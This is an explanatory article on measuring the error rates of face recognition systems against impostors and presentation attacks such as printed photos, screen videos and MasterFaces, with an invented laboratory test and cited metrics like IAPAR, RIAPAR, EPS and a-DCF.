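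The current evaluations show how large the differences can be. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003, or 1 in 33,000, and then measures the FMR among people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk given for NIST in June, presented the results for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023:

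| Both people in the pair | FMR at the same threshold |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

At these rates, a test with 6,240 impostor comparisons would yield about 87 false accepts among the older Nigerian women and most likely none among the young Polish men. A laboratory that tested only the women would find the product unusable, while one that tested only the men at the same setting would find it flawless. NIST suggests that an algorithm can give some groups higher impostor scores because its training data included too few of their faces. Poor photos are not the main cause, since NIST makes these comparisons on high-quality portraits. The pattern varies between algorithms, and Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have a low FMR on Chinese faces.

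Random pairs are a reasonable model of a stranger who picks up a lost phone. Matched pairs are better for an airport gate, because anyone travelling on a stolen passport will prefer one whose owner is of the same sex and roughly the same age. This traveller still counts as a zero-effort impostor, because they have only chosen a convenient victim. It is safest to report both rates and say who took part. Close relatives need a separate warning. FIDO Alliance advises laboratories not to include identical twins among the test subjects, although Grother puts them at 0.7% of the US population. He also quotes Apple, which claims a false match probability of about 1 in 1,000,000 for Face ID but says it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

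### Reading the licit result

A licit test measures how well a system tells people apart. On Replay-Attack, Chingovska and colleagues measured a FAR of 1.47% and an FRR of 2.13% for one older method, while the other three stayed below 0.3% on both. The gap suggests that the first method was less accurate, but twenty people are too few to rank the other three. Large evaluations can make finer distinctions. Biometric Update reported in March 2026 that an Iris ID algorithm ranked only 112th in a NIST test on border photos, with an FNMR of 1.08% at an FMR of 1 in a million.

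The FRR also indicates how often a system will inconvenience its users, provided the test resembles daily use. FIDO Alliance asks for 10 genuine transactions per person with changes of light, pose and expression, but its subjects are practised and motivated to succeed. Beginners in a hurry would probably fail more often. Both rates are needed to judge whether a threshold is usable, because one that kept out every stranger would still be impractical if it also turned away a fifth of the staff.

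None of this is evidence about photos or masks, which copy the features that the system compares. FIDO Alliance notes in its definition of FAR that the rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. A stricter threshold helps against photos only if they score lower than live faces. In the invented test, 157 of the 160 genuine probes reached the threshold, and any photo that preserves enough of the face to score as high as those 157 will reach it too.

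## Running the attack scenario

After the licit test, the invented laboratory keeps its 40 references and its threshold and changes only the probes. Presenters show the camera the 400 attacks, half using printed photos and half using videos on a screen. The system compares each attack only with the reference of the person it imitates.

The laboratory works out the IAPAR, the share of attacks that the system accepts, separately for each species. The invented results, with the licit figure for comparison, are:

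| Invented test | Comparisons | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-effort impostors | 6,240 | 6 | FAR 0.096% |
| Printed photos | 200 | 150 | IAPAR 75% |
| Screen videos | 200 | 184 | IAPAR 92% |

At this threshold, a stranger showing their own face gets in about once in a thousand attempts, while someone holding up a photo of the account holder gets in three times out of four.

### One target per attack

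Each of the 400 attacks should be compared only with the reference of the person it imitates. The system accepted 334 of them, or 83.5% for the two species together. If the software compared every attack with all 40 references, as it did with the genuine probes in the licit test, there would be 16,000 comparisons, and 15,600 of them would pair an attack with someone it doesn't imitate. An attacker wouldn't use a print of Anna's face to log in as Ben, and most of these comparisons would fail because the people look different. If they succeeded as often as zero-effort impostors do, the system would accept about 15 of them, and the overall rate would be (334 + 15) / 16,000, or 2.2%.

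The diluted rate would also depend on how many people enrol. Each attack has only one real target, so doubling the number of people would roughly halve the rate without making the system any safer. The mismatched comparisons are still useful as a separate check. If a print of Anna often matched other people's references too, the tester would know that something about the print, such as blur, was producing high scores regardless of whose face it showed.

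By the same rule, an attack succeeds only if the system accepts it as the target. Fitzsimmons and Czajka, whose optical attack projects a target's face over somebody else's, appear to have counted more broadly. At an FMR of 1%, they report their highest IAPAR, 13.67% of video frames, for ArcFace. None of the accepted frames matched the target, and nearly all of them matched a third person whose face was not used in the attack. To benefit from this, an attacker would have had to claim that person's identity without any reason to choose it. When only matches with the target count, ArcFace's IAPAR drops to 0.00%, and the most vulnerable of the five networks is buffalo_l, at 7.26%.

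### Instruments designed to match many people

Some attackers don't mind whose account they open. ISO/IEC mentions the term "wolf artefacts" for instruments meant to impersonate any enrolled person. The tester does need to compare each of these instruments with every reference, because a match with anyone is a success.

Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, studied a digital version of this attack. MasterFaces are computer-generated faces that recognition software tends to match with many different people. Follow-up studies had found the earlier ones no better than ordinary strangers' faces against modern systems, but Paik and colleagues fitted theirs to the particular software under attack. They suppose that an attacker has Q tries at an account, with a different face each time, and measure

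impersonation rate = (references matched by at least one of the Q faces) / (all references)

One of their two sets of targets has 10,572 people. Five faces therefore need 52,860 comparisons, but the denominator is still 10,572, and a person whom three of the faces match counts once. Since extra tries help any impostor, the fair baseline is an attacker who uses the same number of strangers' faces picked at random. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000 the results on this set were:

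| System | Tries | Random faces | MasterFaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace, an open-source network | 5 | 0.055% | 0.445% |
| ElasticFace | 30 | 0.331% | 2.197% |
| Amazon's commercial service | 5 | 0.055% | 0.158% |
| Amazon's commercial service | 30 | 0.332% | 1.039% |

These rates are much lower than the 75% for a printed photo, but this attacker has no picture of the victim. The rates are not IAPARs, because Paik and colleagues compared digital files and never showed the faces to a camera. Printing a MasterFace or displaying it on a screen might well lower its match rate.

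Forty people are far too few for such a test. At a rate of 0.158%, the invented laboratory would expect 0.06 accounts to be opened, which in practice means none. A tester who wants to include these instruments needs thousands of references and should report the instruments as a separate species, because mixing them with targeted attacks would bring back the dilution that the one-target rule prevents.

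### Averages that hide an attack

Zero-effort impostors and attacks are both negatives, which makes it tempting to combine them into one error rate. For the invented test this gives

(6 + 150 + 184) / (6,240 + 200 + 200) = 340 / 6,640 = 5.1%

The system keeps out 95% of intruders only for a mixture in which 94% of them make no effort to spoof it. A reader who saw only the 95% figure would not know that it depends on this mixture.

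That mixture depends on the ratio of impostors to attacks in the test. In an example from Chingovska and colleagues, with N people and one attack per genuine sample, full cross-comparison produces N − 1 impostors for every attack. The pooled rate therefore moves closer to the FAR as more people enrol. If the invented laboratory had tested 400 people and found the same three rates, the pooled figure would have been 0.6%.

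There is also no single correct mixture of attacks and other attempts, because the likelihood of an attack depends on where the system is used. Chingovska and colleagues contrast airport gates, where staff are watching and attacks are unlikely, with portable devices, which nobody supervises. The laboratory chose the number of attacks, 400, so its results don't show how often attacks occur in use. An operator who wants a single risk figure has to estimate that frequency from another source, such as fraud records.

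Averaging over species is a milder version of the same mistake. ISO/IEC gives the example of two systems facing ten species. The first detects every attack of nine species and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The second detects 85% of each species. The first has the better average, but attackers who learn about the tenth species can defeat it every time, while the second still detects 85% of attacks of any of the ten species. The first would be the better choice only if the operator could prevent the use of the tenth species, for instance by posting a guard who would notice it. The same reasoning applies to the acceptance rates of a whole system.

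The average also depends on which species the laboratory includes. Adding ten more easy species would raise the first system's average from 90% to 95%, and leaving out the hard one would raise it to 100%. The rate for the worst species changes only when a laboratory adds a more effective species or drops the worst one. ISO/IEC defends using the worst rate because attackers will choose the most effective instrument within their means. It concedes that attackers who know less than the laboratory, or who pick whatever is easiest to make, would succeed less often.

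With few presentations, though, the highest of many measured rates tends to be higher than the true rate. Suppose ten species all have a true IAPAR of 15% and the laboratory presents each 20 times. At least one of them has about a 50% chance of measuring 30% or more by luck. A laboratory can guard against this by retesting the species that appears worst with new presentations.

None of these figures applies to untested species. ISO/IEC states this explicitly for detectors, because there may be far too many possible instruments for any set of them to be representative. The same reasoning applies to whole systems. Testing more species reduces this limitation but does not remove it. In the second edition of its profile for mobile devices, ISO/IEC raised the best-practice minimum from three species to six.

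### What counts as one attack

Two laboratories that both report testing a "printed photo" may have tested quite different instruments. ISO/IEC therefore requires a report to explain how the creators made and prepared the instruments, how much skill and time this took, and whether they could do it consistently. The report must also give the number of instruments made from each source, the number of presentations of each instrument, the presenters' training, and any changes of method during the test. Some instruments wear out with use, and if one is failing by its fifth presentation, the IAPAR partly measures its durability. A public version of the report may leave out sensitive details, such as the formulation of a species.

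A presentation can be a single attempt or a whole transaction with several attempts, so the report has to say which. An IAPAR for single attempts doesn't determine how often an attacker succeeds when allowed several tries. In the invented test, the 150 accepted prints could consist of 5 acceptances for each of 30 people and none for the other 10, in which case a second try with the same print would be pointless. But the 50 failures could also be spread so that each of the 40 people had at least one print accepted, and an attacker with five tries would open every account. Both patterns give an IAPAR of 75%. A report can distinguish them by also giving the number of people for whom at least one attack succeeded.

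Fitzsimmons and Czajka report match rates per frame and per video. For the network AdaFace, 5.52% of the frames in their attack videos matched the target at an FMR of 1%, and 22 of the 100 videos had at least one accepted frame. They sampled about 85 frames per video, so almost every video would have contained a match if frames had matched independently. The accepted frames must therefore have been concentrated in a minority of videos. The per-frame rate is the better measure for a system that decides from one picture, although here it averages over strong and weak projections. The per-video rate is closer to the result for a system that keeps checking frames and accepts the first match.

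Some presentations produce no decision because the camera doesn't register a face or the picture is too poor to compare. Suppose this had happened with 20 of the 200 invented prints, all of them among the 50 failures. The rate would be 150/200, or 75%, if those 20 count as attacks, and 150/180, or 83%, if they don't. *Measure biometric unlock security*, the protocol for testing Android phones, leaves out any try in which the phone couldn't get enough data to attempt a match. Leaving them out suits a test of the comparison itself. A tester who wants to know how often an attacker gets in should count every presentation, because an attack that produces no decision has still failed.

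Under ISO/IEC, evaluators of detectors and capture equipment define in advance what counts as a non-response, such as no image within five seconds, and report how often it occurs for each species. ISO/IEC adds that designers may prefer no response to an error message, because an attacker could learn how the defence works from any response. For verification tests, the report must list the feedback messages and state what the system does after the last failed attempt.

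Some systems update the stored reference after each successful verification to keep up with changes in a person's appearance. An accepted attack could then alter the reference and make later attacks by the same method match more easily, which would spoil the whole run. The FIDO Alliance has the laboratory let such a system adapt to its legitimate users first and then turn updating off.

### Finding the strongest attack first

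An attacker who can buy the same model of phone can practise on it in private, so a test that shows every instrument in one standard way, without practice, tends to understate the danger. Testers usually address this by working in two phases.

ISO/IEC describes its method for attack detectors, but the method works equally well for whole systems. In the first phase, the evaluator tries a range of instruments. Any that get through at least once go on to a second phase of much more thorough testing, where an instrument counts as successful if its error rate exceeds a limit set beforehand. In the strictest version the limit is zero, so one further success is enough. The evaluator should also try to improve instruments that fall short by refining how they are made or presented.

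In Android's first phase, called calibration, the tester varies the instrument's position and the conditions around it to find the arrangement that unlocks the phone most reliably for each species. The protocol recommends calibrating on people of different sexes, ages and ethnic groups, because a weakness may affect only some of them. In the second phase, the tester uses the best arrangement to make at least 10 attempts on each of at least 10 enrolled people. Only these second-phase attempts count toward the acceptance rate.

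Separating the phases matters because an instrument can pass the first by luck. If an evaluator tries 20 instruments once each, and each works one time in ten, about two will succeed, and both will appear to have a success rate of 100%. Fifty new presentations of each would bring the estimate down to around 10%. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. An instrument that works one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing five first-phase tries in a row, and an evaluator who then discards it will never learn that it works.

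The two phases also serve different purposes. A few presentations are enough to establish that an attack can succeed repeatedly, as ISO/IEC notes, but estimating how often it succeeds takes many. The estimate applies to an attacker who has already found a good method. Someone holding up a photo for the first time would probably succeed less often.

### Few faces, many presentations

The 200 presentations in the invented example aren't independent trials, because each person's print was presented five times. Treating them as independent gives a 95% Wilson interval of 69% to 80% for the IAPAR of 75%. If each person's five results were always the same, the data would be equivalent to only 40 independent trials, and the interval would be 60% to 86%. The correct width is probably between these two, and the laboratory can estimate the interval by resampling people, keeping each person's five results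 together.

The same caution applies to a perfect score. Zero acceptances in 200 independent trials would allow a true rate of up to about 1.5%, by the rule of 3. If presentations of the same face always gave the same result, the 200 trials would be equivalent to only 40 independent ones, one per person, and the limit would be about 7%. Android's minimum of 10 people with 10 attempts each gives a limit of about 3% if all 100 attempts are independent, but about 26% if each person's attempts always give the same result. A laboratory that wants a tighter limit should recruit more people before adding attempts per person.

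Android's advice on sample size doesn't account for variation between people. It recommends a margin of error of 5 percentage points, for which its table lists 385 attempts per person, or about 32 hours of work to test 10 people. The figure of 385 comes from the standard formula for independent trials at a true rate of 50%, the rate that requires the most attempts. At a rate of 7%, about 100 independent attempts would give the same margin. Making 385 attempts on each of 10 people would measure the risk to those 10 very precisely but reveal little about the risk to other people.

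An interval of this kind does not account for differences between laboratories. Another team might print better photos or present them more skilfully, and ISO/IEC warns that laboratories will not necessarily reproduce each other's rates. It even says that a detector error rate above zero proves only that the instrument can succeed. That is a little too strict when the same team has tested two systems with the same instruments, because a large difference between the systems is then informative. But the warning is a good reason not to treat 75% as a fixed property of the system.

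### Why an attack fails

A system can reject an attack for several reasons. According to ISO/IEC, an instrument meant to impersonate a particular person has to look natural to any attack detector, pass the system's quality checks and match the target's reference. A test that records only "accept" or "reject" can't show which requirement a rejected instrument failed. The invented system has no detector, so its 50 rejected prints failed either a quality check or the comparison, and the laboratory would need the scores to know which.

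A low acceptance rate may also mean that the attack artefacts were poorly made. Ibsen and colleagues cite a study of 3D masks in which the highest IAPAR was 28.20%, at a FAR of 0.1%, although most of the other mask tests they cite gave more than 78%. A stricter threshold, a better recognition system or worse masks could each explain the gap, and the acceptance rate alone isn't enough to tell which did. Android deals with this by requiring testers to show that each species would pass verification with the attack detector switched off or absent. If a species wouldn't pass, the tests with it are invalid.

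Requiring that an attack instrument match works well for a product with a detector, but it is circular for a system without one. The acceptance rate is then the evidence that the instrument matches, so discarding every species that failed would leave only successful attacks in the report. A tester can instead show the same instruments to other recognition systems. If several accept them and one doesn't, the instruments are probably good enough and that system is probably more resistant.

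A low IAPAR can also come from a system that rejects nearly everybody. Testers can't detect this from the attack list alone, so ISO/IEC requires them to report the FRR and the RIAPAR, which is the sum of the FRR and IAPAR, alongside the IAPAR. In the invented test, the FRR at the same threshold is only 1.9%, so a general tendency to reject doesn't explain why the system rejected a quarter of the prints.

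## Setting the threshold and summarising the errors

Every error rate in the two scenarios depends on the threshold. Suppose the invented laboratory had fixed a second, stricter threshold on its development set, and had then applied both thresholds to the same 160 genuine probes, 6,240 impostor comparisons and 400 attacks:

| Invented test | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
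| FRR | 1.9% | 10% |
| FAR | 0.096% | 0% |
| IAPAR, printed photos | 75% | 40% |
| IAPAR, screen videos | 92% | 60% |
| IAPAR, both species pooled | 83.5% | 50% |

The stricter threshold stops another 134 attacks and the last 6 impostors, but it rejects 16 genuine probes instead of 3. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often genuine users, impostors and attackers appear, and how serious each kind of error is.

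### Fixing the threshold before the test

A tester normally derives the threshold from the development set, using one of two rules. The equal error rate (EER) rule picks the threshold at which FAR and FRR are as close as possible:

τ = arg min |FAR(τ, D_dev) − FRR(τ, D_dev)|

Here "arg min" means the value of τ that makes the expression smallest, and D_dev is the development set. Under the other rule, the tester starts from a target FAR, ranks the impostor scores and sets the threshold so that only that share of them reaches it. With 6,240 impostor comparisons and a target of 0.1%, the threshold would be the sixth-highest score, so it would depend on only a few comparisons.

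The EER rule is convenient because it requires no decision about which error matters more, but that is also its weakness. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, a paper on verifying speakers by voice, note that an application generally needs either few false rejections or few false accepts, and that the EER can't be adjusted to suit that need. A target FAR is better for an operator with a security requirement. A target of 0.1% might produce the invented laboratory's original rates, a FAR of 0.096% and an FRR of 1.9%.

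The tester applies the same threshold to the test set. The FAR there will usually differ from the target, and the size of the difference indicates how well the threshold transfers to new people. A tester who chooses the threshold on the test set loses this information, because the threshold was chosen to meet the target on that set. For example, placing the threshold just above the highest of the 6,240 impostor scores would give a FAR of zero for any system, even one that assigned scores at random.

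The same mistake is harder to spot in a graph. Researchers often plot FAR against FRR over all thresholds, as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) or detection error trade-off (DET) curve. To compare two systems, a reader picks a FAR, say 0.1%, and reads off the two FRRs. As Chingovska and colleagues explain, this sets each system's threshold using the test data, so nobody running the system would have known it in advance. The curves still show the trade-off within one system well. For comparisons, Chingovska and colleagues prefer the expected performance curve, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2005. Each point on it shows the test-set error at a threshold fixed on the development set, for one weighting of the two errors.

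### A separate threshold for each scenario

Some early studies set a separate threshold for each scenario, which can badly mislead a reader who mixes the two sets of results. In the invented test, a report could combine the FRR of 1.9% from the original threshold with the print IAPAR of 40% from the stricter one, even though no setting of the system achieves both.

Chingovska and colleagues note that computing a threshold from genuine users and attacks alone means assuming that every misuse of the system is an attack. Such a threshold is sensible for an attack detector, but a verification system must also reject strangers showing their own faces.

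Separate thresholds are still useful for diagnosis. The EER between genuine users and impostors measures how well their scores separate, and the EER between genuine users and attacks does the same for that pair. Shim and colleagues advise anyone who must report EERs to report just these two. One of their results shows why both are needed. They combined a speaker verifier with an attack detector and measured an EER of 0.65% against attacks but 44.45% against other speakers. Random scores would give 50%, so the combination could hardly tell speakers apart. With a different internal threshold, the same two components had EERs of 0.91% and 0.74% respectively, so anyone comparing only the attack EERs would have chosen the first version.

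### One threshold from the licit scenario

Most studies now set the threshold on licit scores and apply the same threshold to the attacks. Both scenarios then have the same FRR, and the tester can report FAR and IAPAR side by side. The invented laboratory set its original threshold this way.

This procedure has several advantages. It matches how an operator without attack data would set a system's threshold, so the IAPAR measures the product as people would use it. Impostor scores are also plentiful, because each new volunteer adds comparisons with everybody else, whereas someone has to make and present every attack. Finally, a threshold that ignores attacks can't be tuned too closely to one laboratory's prints.

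Chingovska and colleagues object that it is unfair to judge a system on a class of input that was not used to set its threshold. They argue that ignoring attacks when setting the threshold makes the system needlessly vulnerable, and on Replay-Attack such thresholds accept around nine attacks in ten. They also used artificial scores to compare a licit threshold with one that takes attacks into account. The two thresholds are the same when attacks carry no weight. As the weight grows, the IAPAR stays the same with the licit threshold, and the combined error rises faster than with the threshold that accounts for attacks.

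A threshold tuned to a criterion that includes attacks should do better on that criterion, so the comparison doesn't show that measurements at the licit threshold are wrong. An IAPAR of 75% is a correct measurement of a system set at that threshold. The objection is much stronger as advice to an operator who expects attacks and is still choosing a threshold.

### One threshold that weighs attacks as well

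A threshold set by treating attacks and zero-effort impostors as one negative class has the same fault as the pooled error rate. Attacks get less weight as the test includes more people, even though nobody chose to weight them less.

Chingovska and colleagues make the weight explicit in their Expected Performance and Spoofability (EPS) framework. It has two parameters, both between 0 and 1. The first, ω, is the weight of attacks relative to zero-effort impostors:

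FARω = ω · IAPAR + (1 − ω) · FAR

The second, β, is the weight of all false accepts relative to false rejects. The threshold comes from the development set and balances the two weighted errors:

τ* = arg min |β · FARω(τ, D_dev) − (1 − β) · FRR(τ, D_dev)|

The tester then measures the weighted error rate on the test set:

WER = β · FARω(τ*, D_test) + (1 − β) · FRR(τ*, D_test)

When ω = 0, attacks are ignored and the threshold is the same as in the licit scenario. When β = 0.5, the threshold rule becomes an EER rule with FARω in place of FAR, and the weighted error is the average of FARω and FRR. An operator can interpret ω as the expected share of attacks among all attempts to misuse the system, or as the relative harm of letting an attacker in. A high-security site would set β near 1.

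The result is a surface over two parameters, which is hard to compare between systems, so Chingovska and colleagues usually fix β and plot the error against ω. Curves over β need some care at their ends, where the weighted error falls to zero. At β = 0 only false rejects count, so the rule sets a threshold that accepts everyone, and at β = 1 it sets one that accepts no one.

For the invented test, with β = 0.5 and the two species pooled, the weighted errors are:

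| Weight of attacks, ω | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| 0.24 | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 0.5 | 21.8% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 42.7% | 30.0% |

The original threshold has the lower error when ω is below about 0.24, and the stricter one does above that. Pooling the species makes little difference here, since the crossing point is 0.23 for prints alone and 0.25 for screen videos alone. The choice of β matters far more. At β = 0.8 the crossing point drops to 0.06, so the stricter threshold has the lower error even with a small share of attacks. At β = 0.2 the crossing point rises to 0.97.

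The table compares two fixed thresholds, so each column rises in a straight line. In the full framework the threshold moves with ω, and the curve's shape depends on how much the attack scores overlap with those of genuine users. Chingovska describes the typical cases. If attacks score well below genuine users, the curve is almost flat, because the threshold doesn't need to change. If the scores overlap somewhat, IAPAR falls steeply with a small rise in the weighted error. If they overlap almost completely, the weighted error climbs steeply and IAPAR falls only slowly. The invented system is close to this last case, because half the attacks still succeed when it rejects a tenth of its genuine probes. Chingovska says that adjusting the threshold doesn't replace attack detection.

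The threshold rule balances the two weighted errors, but the framework scores a system by their sum, and the threshold that balances them may not minimise that sum. Suppose the invented development set had the same rates as the test set, and the laboratory could choose only between its two thresholds. At β = 0.5, the rule would switch to the stricter threshold at an ω of about 0.09, so for ω between 0.09 and 0.24 it would select the threshold with the higher weighted error. A tester who wants the lowest weighted error should minimise the sum on the development set, an option Chingovska and colleagues mention for the older expected performance curve.

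They also offer a single-number summary, the area under the curve over ω, which is an average that treats every value of ω as equally likely. For the two invented thresholds, this average is 21.8% at the original and 17.5% at the stricter one. If ω is limited to the range from 0 to 0.2, the averages are 5.2% and 7.5%, so the original threshold now has the lower error. The framework allows such limits, and the summary means little unless the report states which limits were used.

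The framework needs a single score for each presentation. If a separate attack detector gives only a fixed yes or no, changing ω can't adjust that decision.

### Adding IAPAR and FRR

ISO/IEC's own summary, RIAPAR, has no weights to choose:

RIAPAR(τ) = IAPAR(τ) + FRR(τ)

The standard illustrates RIAPAR, the sum of IAPAR and FRR, with sketched score distributions. One threshold gives an IAPAR of 0% and an FRR of 65%, for a RIAPAR of 65%. Another gives an IAPAR of 41% and an FRR of 1%, for a RIAPAR of 42%. The first threshold is therefore worse by this measure, despite its perfect IAPAR. Another sketch shows a threshold chosen to reduce the sum, with an IAPAR of 3%, an FRR of 4% and a RIAPAR of 7%. A RIAPAR this low is possible only if most attacks score below most genuine users.

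For screen videos, the more successful species in the invented test, RIAPAR is 93.9% at the original threshold and 70% at the stricter one. A system that accepted everybody would have an IAPAR of 100% and an FRR of 0%, and one that decided by coin toss would have 50% of each, so both would have a RIAPAR of 100%. At its original threshold, the invented system is therefore hardly better than chance at telling the account holder from a video of them.

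RIAPAR implicitly gives IAPAR and FRR equal weight and leaves out FAR. For a given set of attacks, it is twice the EPS weighted error at ω = 1 and β = 0.5, so an operator who set the threshold by minimising RIAPAR would be assuming that all intruders use attack instruments. The speaker system that resisted attacks but could hardly tell speakers apart would score well on this measure. A RIAPAR of 42% could also mean an IAPAR of 41% and an FRR of 1%, or the reverse. RIAPAR is therefore meaningful only alongside FAR, FRR and IAPAR.

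Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch (2020), in *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations*, trace the measure to a 2017 paper by Scherhag and colleagues on morphed faces. The original formula was 1 + (IAPAR − (1 − FNMR)), which simplifies to the present sum when FNMR and FRR are the same. Rathgeb and colleagues applied it to a commercial face recognition system and 428 comparisons in which people had used makeup to resemble somebody else:

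| FMR | FNMR | IAPAR | RIAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 6.274% | 0.000% | 6.274% |
| 0.01% | 0.083% | 2.103% | 2.186% |
| 0.1% | 0.028% | 6.308% | 6.336% |
| 1% | 0.028% | 17.056% | 17.084% |

The sum is lowest at an FMR of 0.01%. Moving from there to the strictest threshold would stop the remaining 9 successful attacks but reject about 6% more of the genuine comparisons. The strictest row is also the least certain, because an FMR of 0.001% corresponds to between one and two false matches in the 144,032 impostor comparisons. Rathgeb and colleagues took their genuine comparisons from another collection because the makeup collection had almost no natural variation between pictures of the same person. That was reasonable, but it means the two parts of the sum come from different groups of people.

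### Cost functions from speaker verification

Speaker verification has the same problem, with recorded and synthetic speech in place of photos and masks. Researchers in that field have long summarised errors as an expected cost, calculated with a detection cost function (DCF). This function multiplies each error rate by the cost of that error and by the expected share of attempts in which it could occur. According to *t-DCF* (2018), NIST has endorsed the DCF since 1996 for its speaker recognition evaluations.

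Shim and colleagues add attacks as a third class and call the result the architecture-agnostic detection cost function, or a-DCF. With G for genuine users, Z for zero-effort impostors and A for attacks, it can be written as

a-DCF(τ) = C_G · π_G · FRR(τ) + C_Z · π_Z · FAR(τ) + C_A · π_A · IAPAR(τ)

where each C is the cost of an error and each π the expected share of attempts, with the three shares adding up to 1. Setting π_A to zero gives back the ordinary DCF.

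This is the EPS weighted error on a different scale. Write G, Z and A for the three products of cost and share. Then

ω = A / (Z + A)

β = (Z + A) / (G + Z + A)

and the weighted error equals the a-DCF divided by G + Z + A. The practical difference is that an operator supplies shares and costs, which have a plain meaning, instead of two abstract weights. The EPS threshold rule is a separate matter, since it balances errors instead of minimising their cost.

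Shim and colleagues use two example settings. Both make a false accept of either kind ten times as costly as a false reject, and both assume that 1% of attempts come from zero-effort impostors. Attacks make up 5% of attempts in one setting and 1% in the other. To make the results easier to read, they divide the cost by that of the cheaper of two trivial systems, one that accepts everybody and one that rejects everybody. A value above 1 is then worse than ignoring the camera altogether. Applied to the invented test, with the species pooled, these settings give:

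| Share of attempts that are attacks | ω | β | Cost at original threshold | Cost at stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

The stricter threshold has the lower expected loss if 5% of attempts are attacks, and the original one does if 1% are. With these error weights, the expected losses are equal when about 2.3% of attempts are attacks.

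Shim and colleagues report minimum costs for their own systems, which they find by varying the threshold over the test data until the cost is lowest. They note that a system in real use must have its threshold set before it sees the test data. Their figures therefore show what a system could achieve with an ideal threshold, and an operator should expect somewhat worse results. *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024) also uses the a-DCF as a quantity to optimise when building a system.

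The older tandem detection cost function, or t-DCF, has the same three terms but assumes a particular design. A speaker verifier and an attack detector each produce a score and have their own threshold, and the system accepts only if both agree. The calculation treats their decisions as independent within each class of input. One version holds the verifier fixed, so that the cost depends only on the detector's two errors:

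t-DCF = C₀ + C₁ · (genuine speech rejected) + C₂ · (attacks accepted)

The constants contain the costs, the shares and the verifier's own errors. This suited the ASVspoof competitions on detecting fake speech, because the organisers could supply the verifier and its threshold while entrants worked on detectors. The 2018 paper ranked entries from two of these competitions both by the detector's EER alone and by t-DCF.

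A t-DCF can't be calculated in the ordinary way for a system that produces only one score, which is why Shim and colleagues wanted a more general measure, the a-DCF. It suits the invented face system, which has no detector. Shim and colleagues tested the a-DCF only on speech but say it could apply to other biometric traits, and nothing in the formula is specific to voices.

### How much the weights are guesswork

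Shim and colleagues accept that the data don't supply ω, the costs or the share of attempts that will be attacks, so the evaluator has to assume values that suit the application. In their experiments they gave attacks and impostors the same cost, on the principle that an error is an error, although they acknowledge that a fraudster may do more damage than somebody who gets in by accident.

The usual reply is that leaving attacks out gives them a weight of zero. This seems right for choosing a threshold. A licit threshold is the one an operator would choose if attacks never happened or did no harm, which is a worse guess than most for an unattended phone. The reply is less convincing as an argument for a combined error rate, because a tester who sets a licit threshold and reports the IAPAR separately still lets readers apply their own weight to attacks.

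The guess often doesn't have to be precise, either. With β at 0.5, the invented operator needs to know only whether ω is above or below 0.24. The operator can also compare the two thresholds without weights. The stricter one rejects about 81 more of every 1,000 genuine attempts and stops 335 more of every 1,000 attacks. If there are 1,000 genuine attempts for every attack, that is about 240 extra rejections for each additional attack stopped, which may be acceptable for a bank's payment system but probably not for a gym's front door.

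A system that becomes known for accepting photos will attract more photo attacks, so an ω estimated from last year's fraud records may soon be too low. A threshold tuned to prints and screens could also be too low for a mask that scores higher than either. It is therefore safer to publish FRR, FAR and the IAPAR of each species at one threshold fixed beforehand, and to add a weighted figure, with its weights stated, for readers who can use it.

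### Thresholds set on synthetic faces

All these procedures assume a development set that resembles the people and cameras the system will be used with. Real faces are hard to collect for legal and privacy reasons, so Apila (2026), in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, tested computer-generated faces as a substitute. The background to the study is the European Union's new Entry/Exit System for border control, whose rules set target error rates for the central system but don't specify how member states should set their own thresholds.

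Apila used EdgeFace, a small recognition network, and two collections of synthetic faces. FLUXSyn-ID has 14,889 synthetic people, each with a document-style picture and live-style ones, and Syn-Multi-PIE has 10,000 people with controlled changes in pose and lighting. For each collection, Apila applied the licit procedure with synthetic impostors, comparing 100 million pairs of different people and setting thresholds at target FMRs from 0.1% down to 0.001%.

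The two collections gave very different thresholds for the same target FMR. At an FMR of 0.1%, the cosine similarity threshold was 0.492 with FLUXSyn-ID and 0.640 with Syn-Multi-PIE. Even the strictest FLUXSyn-ID threshold, 0.630 for an FMR of 0.001%, was lower than the loosest Syn-Multi-PIE threshold.

Apila then applied the thresholds to real photos. Color FERET contains frontal pictures taken under controlled conditions, rather like passport photos, and CFPW contains pictures with large changes of expression and light. The results for the 0.1% target were:

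| Source of the threshold | FNMR on Color FERET | FMR on Color FERET | FNMR on CFPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-Multi-PIE | 0.329% | 0.0002% | 28.47% |
| Both synthetic collections combined | 0.000% | 0.0003% | 14.21% |

FLUXSyn-ID also gave an FNMR of 0.000% on Color FERET, with an FMR of 0.0007%. Apila concludes that its thresholds transfer reasonably well to controlled photos. Few genuine users are rejected, but the thresholds are poorly calibrated, because the real FMR was about 140 times lower than the target. A threshold that is too strict does no harm on easy photos, but on hard ones the Syn-Multi-PIE threshold rejected more than a quarter of genuine comparisons.

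The likely reason is that the network scores the faces of different synthetic people as too similar. Their average similarity was 0.107 in FLUXSyn-ID and 0.199 in Syn-Multi-PIE, compared with 0.015 in both collections of real photos. Apila stresses the extreme end of the impostor scores, where a small mismatch shifts a low-FMR threshold a lot. The error can also go in the dangerous direction, so that the system accepts too many impostors. The FLUXSyn-ID threshold for an FMR of 0.1% gave an FMR of 2.39% on Syn-Multi-PIE, about 24 times the target.

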